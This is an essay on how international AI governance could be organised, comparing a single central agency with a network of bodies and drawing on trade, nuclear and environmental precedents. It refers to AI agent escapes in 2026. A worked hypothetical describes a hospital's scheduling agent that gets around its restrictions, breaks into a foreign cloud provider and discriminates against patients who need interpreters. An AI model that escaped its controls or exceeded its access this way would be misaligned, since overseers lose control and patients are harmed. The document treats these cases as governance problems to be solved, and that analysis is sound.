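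Other governments cannot make the two powers agree, and progress on the much simpler incident channel has been slow. A deal between the two could also look like an attempt to keep advanced AI for themselves. As training gets cheaper, they would need the cooperation of more countries every year, including some that had no say in the original terms.

A coalition of other states could act without waiting for universal agreement. The signatories of the Call could agree on tests, set up a shared system for reporting incidents and train inspectors. A small club like this can move quickly, as the 19 countries did on tariffs in 1947. Cihon and colleagues also describe a climate precedent, the US-led Asia-Pacific Partnership. According to some scholars, while the UN talks were stuck, the partnership helped by getting voluntary commitments from countries that Kyoto did not bind.

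A coalition without the United States and China can't limit most frontier AI. Any tests it required for models sold in member states wouldn't cover models that companies kept in their home countries. If the coalition demanded too much, some members might also leave rather than lose access to American models or chips.

Starting with the UN would give every state a voice, including those that would suffer from a catastrophe but have no AI industry. The UN's panel and Global Dialogue already exist, and China is more willing than the United States to discuss global rules there. But as in Paris, governments might weaken the text to keep the United States in, and it might leave anyway. The General Assembly could set up an institution without American support, but it could not force the United States to admit inspectors.

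The UN is a reasonable place to start for norms and scientific assessment, because wide membership is useful there and a missing state does limited damage. A US-China agreement is the most important step for limiting dangerous AI, and no agreement among other states can replace it. Since nobody knows when the two countries will be ready to agree, the coalition should begin the technical work now.

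That work will be most useful if the United States and China can adopt it later without joining the coalition. Cihon and colleagues discuss this approach for military AI, with states negotiating several separate treaties so that a powerful country can ratify some and refuse others. The coalition could likewise offer its incident format, model tests and inspection methods as separate agreements. The United States and China might accept the incident format first, since they already need one for their own channel.

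## Combining the tasks in one agency or keeping them apart

States could adopt an incident format, model tests and inspection methods as separate agreements and still have one agency run them all, or they could give each to a different body. Cihon and colleagues compare these approaches by looking at how governments have organised trade, the environment and other subjects. They treat centralisation as a matter of degree. Trade is highly centralised because most of it comes under the WTO, while hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment.

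### What a central agency could do better

A central agency would have more power over its members and other organisations than separate bodies would. Under the WTO's most-favoured-nation rule, for example, a country that cuts a tariff for one member generally has to cut it for all. The WTO became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. A strong AI agency might have a similar influence on the bodies that write rules for AI in aircraft or ships. That would help if the agency's rules were good. But the environmental negotiators gave up a useful tool, since the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members had helped to protect the ozone layer.

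The Montreal Protocol also shows how separate treaties can work against each other. It encouraged companies to replace ozone-depleting gases with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. No agency had the authority to settle the conflict with climate policy. The Protocol's members did not agree to phase down HFCs until 2016, 29 years after adopting the treaty.

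AI could produce a similar conflict. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* notes that giving more countries access to AI conflicts with preventing misuse. China's organisation WAICO, which promotes open-source AI, might help a country publish a model's weights while an enforcement body was trying to stop them from spreading. A single agency would at least have to notice the contradiction. However, separate bodies can correct such mistakes, if slowly. Governments ended the conflict over HFCs by amending the ozone treaty, without creating a central environmental agency.

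A central agency should also be cheaper. Separate bodies each have to hire AI experts, who are scarce and expensive, and their members have to attend more meetings and write more reports. If nine bodies work on AI, a company with 18 policy staff can send two people to each, while a small country's only AI official has to skip most. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026), a group of civil society organisations, complains that parallel processes make it hard for poorer communities to take part.

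*Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) cites a UN estimate that by 2024 only the seven G7 countries had joined all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while a hundred other countries had joined none. Cost is only part of the reason, because some of the initiatives admit only selected countries.

### How a central agency could fail

Large institutions take a long time to set up. Governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol for three years and then waited eight more for it to take effect. Cihon and colleagues expect talks on a central AI body to be especially slow, because a few states have far more at stake than the rest and companies know more about the technology than most governments do. Meanwhile, the leading developers could establish their own practices as the norm.

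A single agency might not adapt once it existed. The International Labour Organization, for example, had great difficulty reforming its rule-making in the 1990s. Lobbyists might also find one agency easier to influence than many. But rich companies and powerful states can afford to lobby everywhere, so it isn't clear that several bodies would resist them better.

When a central body breaks down, more work stops at once. Cihon and colleagues use the WTO as their main example of a powerful institution, but the United States by itself shut down the WTO's appeals system. If one AI agency set standards, tested models and inspected data centres, a single member with a similar veto could stop all three, whereas it would have to block each body separately if the tasks were divided.

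An agency that survived but achieved little could also do harm, because governments could point to it as a reason to reject better proposals. Cihon and colleagues therefore conclude that a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They think a well-designed one covering a coherent set of issues could still be an improvement. Members could reduce the danger by renegotiating its rules regularly, or by letting its mandate expire unless they renew it, but this would give opponents regular chances to abolish an agency that works.

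The number of agencies may matter less than who supports them. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund had American backing from the beginning, and their power may have come largely from the United States. A central AI agency that the United States opposed would lack that advantage, however well its founders designed it.

### Forum shopping

When several bodies deal with a subject, governments can choose the one most likely to give the result they want, a practice called forum shopping. Intellectual property is the classic case. Developing countries wanted the UN Conference on Trade and Development to handle intellectual property in trade. Richer countries, led by the United States, pushed the subject first towards the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, despite the developing countries' protests. The resulting WTO agreement, which took effect in 1995,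 was binding, and members could enforce it with trade sanctions. Forum shopping produced stronger rules here, but it favoured the countries that were already powerful.

Weaker parties can use the same tactic. When talks on landmines stalled in the UN's forum for conventional weapons, campaigners and sympathetic governments negotiated the Ottawa Treaty outside it, banning the mines in 1997. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have threatened to do the same. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty. A norm can still be useful if only willing countries adopt it, but a limit on frontier AI agreed this way would miss the countries that matter most.

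Companies and governments already choose between AI forums. Cihon and colleagues noticed that leading AI companies sent representatives to the OECD's expert group but did not seem to give UN meetings the same priority. The United States also preferred the OECD to the panel that Canada and France proposed in 2018.

China has gone further by founding a new organisation. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, describe this as "competitive regime creation", in which states unhappy with existing bodies build a rival. They compared WAICO's planned design with 14 other institutions and agreements. Many of the Western-led ones choose members by shared values and concentrate on rights and safety. WAICO's plan was to admit any state and put development first. A government that dislikes questions about human rights can therefore join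 WAICO instead, but so can countries that the Western-led groups never invited.

A central UN agency would not necessarily prevent any of this. China could have founded WAICO anyway, and the United States could still choose to work through the G7.

### A network of separate bodies

*Envisioning a Global Regime Complex* expects AI to be governed by a regime complex, a set of overlapping bodies, and sees advantages in this arrangement. Governments need to make progress on several subjects at once, and each subject may need different members. Separate bodies can also start with voluntary agreements instead of waiting for a treaty. But the Carnegie paper calls for shared principles from the beginning, and for wide participation on some subjects so that rivals compete less. It cites cyberspace as a warning, because disagreement among the major powers has left the rules there extremely fragmented.

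Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, reject consolidation as premature and call for a "network of networks". They compare it to the internet, where information can take another route if one connection fails. Their main evidence is how AI principles spread, with each body extending earlier work and none in charge of the others. In 2016 Japan proposed that the G7 study AI. The G7 gave the work to the OECD, which adopted AI principles in 2019, and the G20 then drew on them. In 2023 voluntary commitments that companies had made to the White House became the basis for the G7's Hiroshima code, and the OECD went on to build the code's reporting system.

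This is good evidence that a network can spread voluntary norms, but weaker evidence about catastrophic risk. Kerry and colleagues acknowledge that the internet's structure also helped harmful information spread, and that engineers had to add security and privacy protections later. It may not be possible to add protections after an AI catastrophe.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* supports networked governance by citing Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage fisheries and water without a single controller. But the successful communities she studied generally had monitors, often the users themselves. Governments can't easily see a rival's training runs the way fishermen can see a neighbour's boat. Ostrom's work therefore supports having several bodies, but doesn't suggest they could do without inspectors.

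A network also has to divide the work sensibly, which the AI bodies have not done very well so far. According to Guey and colleagues, the first systematic study of more than a hundred AI institutions found only weak differences between their functions. Incident reporting is a current example of the overlap. In its material for the UN Dialogue, the OECD (2026) includes AI incidents among the subjects it tracks for policymakers. The EU is introducing mandatory reports, the United States and China have agreed on a channel, and the signatories of the Call for Control want governments to share reports. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that incident sharing was also a subject of talks in which France involved India, Kenya and other partners.

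In 2020 Cihon and colleagues suggested watching whether AI bodies contradict one another, coordinate, and fill gaps without being told to. Six years later there has been some coordination, such as the merger of the Global Partnership on AI with the OECD's work. But no AI body has started to inspect frontier developers, which would fill the largest gap.

*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that overlapping regulators and standards bodies suit commercial AI, but that military and other strategic AI belongs to opposed security systems with incompatible goals. This could explain why governments have created many bodies for norms and none for enforcement, although the US-China incident channel suggests that the two countries recognise some common dangers.

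### Should inspectors do research?

An inspector who has never worked with a large model may not notice that its owner has understated the training compute. Doing research keeps inspectors' knowledge current and helps an agency hire people who would find a career of pure inspection dull. Partly for this reason, Baruch's 1946 plan would have given the proposed nuclear authority its own laboratories.

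The danger of combining the tasks is a dual mandate, in which one agency must both promote a technology and police it. In 1954 Congress made the US Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging civilian nuclear power and regulating its safety. In the early 1970s, tests cast doubt on whether emergency cooling water would reach an overheating reactor core. At public hearings, some of the commission's own experts said it had not taken their concerns seriously enough. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and moved nuclear energy development to a different agency.

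The law that separated regulation from promotion also gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its own research office so that it could check safety claims itself. Arguments about promotion continued after the split. A regulator that is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for cheap electricity may become too cautious. In 2024, Congress told the commission to update its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power.

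The IAEA still has a dual mandate. Its statute requires it to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure that its assistance does not serve military purposes. The assistance gives states a reason to cooperate, and the agency's board can withdraw it. In 2007 the board suspended nearly half of the agency's technical projects with Iran. The agency's dual mandate is less troubling than the American commission's was, partly because the agency does not build power stations and its inspectors belong to a separate department.

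An agency that built frontier AI would have a much worse conflict of interest. The consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues propose, for instance, would run the only advanced laboratory in the world. If the same organisation enforced the ban on other laboratories, it would have to judge its own safety, and it might be too strict with everybody else to protect its monopoly. Its inspectors would also see rivals' methods, which its own developers could use, so states would have good reason to keep them out.

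An enforcement agency can get most of the expertise it needs by testing models and developing inspection methods, without building frontier models itself. If members also wanted it to reward compliance with access to AI, it could buy that access from several companies to be less dependent on any one of them.

### Should scientists set the limits?

AI rules need frequent scientific advice. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and experts find that better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third of what it was. The threshold would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP to stay as strict. If the experts set thresholds themselves, they could make the change at once.

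But a company planning a run of 5 × 10²³ would then have a strong reason to attack the experts' estimate, and its government would have a strong reason to get friendlier experts appointed. The experts might also start choosing findings for their legal effect. The United States opposed even the purely advisory panel that Canada and France proposed, partly because it looked like a regulator.

The Montreal Protocol separates scientific assessment from rule-making without much delay. Expert panels assess the science and the available substitutes, and member governments decide what to do. For gases the treaty already covers, members can tighten the limits by a two-thirds vote if they can't reach consensus, and the change binds all members without new ratification. An AI treaty could use the same procedure for compute thresholds. The UN's scientific panel could supply the evidence now, but it reports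 to a Dialogue that can't pass binding rules.

*International AI Institutions* suggests four hybrids for further research. It lists only what they would combine, but the advantage and conflict in each are fairly predictable.

| Hybrid | What it would combine | Likely advantage | Likely conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consortium | Scientific assessment, joint research and shared scientific benefits | Experts can run the tests that existing evidence lacks | Experts assess their own work |
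| Consensus-building forum | Scientific assessment and political talks, perhaps with emergency response | Governments hear new findings quickly | Governments put pressure on the experts |
| Integrated regulator | Coordination of rules, monitoring and verification | Inspectors can say which rules don't work | The agency prefers rules that are easy to check |
| Centralised control body | Limits on the spread of AI, export controls and control of access, perhaps with verification | The body can cut off a state that cheats | Excluded states build their own suppliers |

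None of the four combines joint research with inspections. The integrated regulator is probably the easiest to defend, because ICAO already combines writing rules and checking compliance in aviation. It would still need a separate body to hear appeals, since inspectors who helped write a rule may be reluctant to admit that it is unclear.

### Bias and catastrophe on one agenda

A separate dispute is about whether to divide the work by subject. One body could deal with both biased hiring software and models that might escape human control, or governments could assign these problems to different bodies.

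Chesterman thinks bias and uncontrollable AI need different responses. He argues that states can deal with bias by making sure that existing human rights and product liability laws apply to AI, but that the world lacks red lines prohibiting AI that people could not control or contain. This is a good argument for focusing scarce diplomatic effort on the red lines. But existing discrimination law does little for a rejected job applicant who can't find out how the software ranked her, so bias may need some new rules too.

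The Global Digital Rights Coalition makes nearly the opposite complaint, that past AI summits focused too narrowly on "AI safety" and neglected harms that people already suffer, such as the exploitation of workers who label data and online violence against women. It wants governance to start from "lived realities, rather than hypothetical future risks". The escapes of AI agents in 2026 have weakened that contrast, because some risks that once sounded hypothetical have now produced real incidents.

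The two camps want some of the same tools. The Coalition also asks for red lines and supports moratoria on high-risk systems, though it bases both on human rights law. Chesterman wants minimum transparency rules so that investigators can trace an AI system's actions to a person, company or state. Good records could help the job applicant find out why the software rejected her and help an inspector find out how an agent got out of a test. Independent testers need access to models in both cases. However, inspecting data centres, which is essential for enforcing a compute limit, reveals almost nothing about bias.

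Combining the subjects could also attract more governments. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) describes more than 1,500 written submissions to the UN Dialogue, in which governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups chose safety. A government that mainly wants skills and computing power might ignore a treaty that only limits dangerous AI, but support those limits in a broader agreement that also offers what it wants.

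The submissions do not show how many respondents care most about catastrophe. The form let them choose up to four of seven themes. One was "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", which could cover a faulty medical tool as well as a model that escapes human control. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, chose safety but not human rights or transparency, then proposed putting all three themes in a single "AI Safety" group. Such a group could bring together supporters of all three, or it could let governments discuss only the easiest theme and claim progress on safety.

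The AI summits show how widening an agenda can weaken attention to catastrophic risk. They began with AI safety, but by the 2025 meeting in Paris the subject had become "AI Action", and many who attended thought it was more like a trade show, according to Chesterman. Concern about bias was not the obvious cause, since promotion of the AI industry crowded out both bias and catastrophic risk. Supporters of work on each issue therefore have a reason to stop treating the other group as their main competitor.

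Time is also limited in a forum that rarely meets, so adding subjects leaves less time for each. If each of the 163 national delegations at the first UN Dialogue had spoken for three minutes, the speeches would have taken more than eight hours of a two-day meeting. A permanent agency has less of this problem because its departments can work on different subjects all year.

Putting everything in one treaty would cause the worst delays. Governments disagree about how far AI governance should rest on human rights, and a limit on dangerous training should not be delayed until they settle that. They can discuss both subjects in one forum and share records and testers while keeping the binding agreements separate.

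### One incident in two systems

The imaginary country of Arvania, discussed earlier, has one AI company. A hospital abroad uses the company's AI agent to schedule operations. One night the agent gets around its restrictions, breaks into a cloud provider in a third country and starts running programs there. The hospital's records later show that the agent had also been giving worse appointments to patients who needed an interpreter.

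| Step | Several bodies | One agency |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The hospital tells its national regulator, which may not recognise the incident as an international one | The hospital's government tells the agency, unless it fears that the agency will leak medical records |
| Warning | The regulator has to find the right officials in the other two countries | The agency warns every member, unless Arvania persuades it to wait |
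| Testing | Testing institutes try to reproduce the behaviour, but the company may refuse them access | The agency can demand the model, but no outside team checks its results |
| Assessment | The UN panel considers whether other models have the same fault, using whatever the company discloses | The agency's scientists may hesitate to criticise colleagues who approved the model |
| New rule | Treaty members receive the panel's findings but may not meet for months | The agency's board can meet within days, but a powerful member may block it |
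| Action | Governments halt the agent in their own territory, perhaps at different times | The agency tells Arvania to halt the agent, and Arvania may refuse |
| Bias | A human rights body investigates if somebody sends it the records | The agency has the records but may treat the bias as a minor matter |

Separate bodies would probably be slow. In the real case of the OpenAI agents, about five months passed between the start of the activity and the European Commission's request for information. Some information sharing between regulators is also optional. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes a case that OpenAI disclosed to both the EU's AI Office and the public. European regulators are allowed to share such information with their American counterparts, but the law does not require it. The duty to report to the AI Office also has important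 limits.

Suppose several bodies share the work, and each of the first six steps in the table depends on a handover that works 90% of the time. All six handovers would then work in only 53% of cases (0.9⁶). One agency might need only two outside handovers, from the hospital's government to the agency and from the agency to Arvania's government. Both would work in 81% of cases (0.9²). If a powerful member also blocked the agency in one case out of five, that figure would fall to 65%.

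Several bodies with backups could do better. If two bodies received every message, and each independently acted on it nine times out of ten, a handover would fail only once in a hundred. All six handovers would then succeed 94% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real backups often fail together, for example because both depend on the same company to disclose an incident. But the calculation supports Kerry and colleagues' case for redundancy if the second body can do the first one's job.

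Backups are easiest to arrange for reports and tests. Two institutes can examine the same model, and a disagreement between them is useful information. Backups are harder to arrange for orders, because in an emergency two authorities might tell the cloud provider to do opposite things. A company could also engage in forum shopping by obeying whichever order suited it. States should therefore agree beforehand on one authority that can order a halt, even if they keep several bodies for the other steps.

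Nuclear safety offers a model for the first two steps. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. They could move quickly partly because the IAEA already existed and could pass on the warnings. *International AI Institutions* lists the convention's procedure as a promising model for AI. An AI version could name one office to receive reports day and night and set a deadline for warning affected countries. The office would also send each report to at least two testing institutes and, in Arvania's case, send the appointment records to a human rights body.
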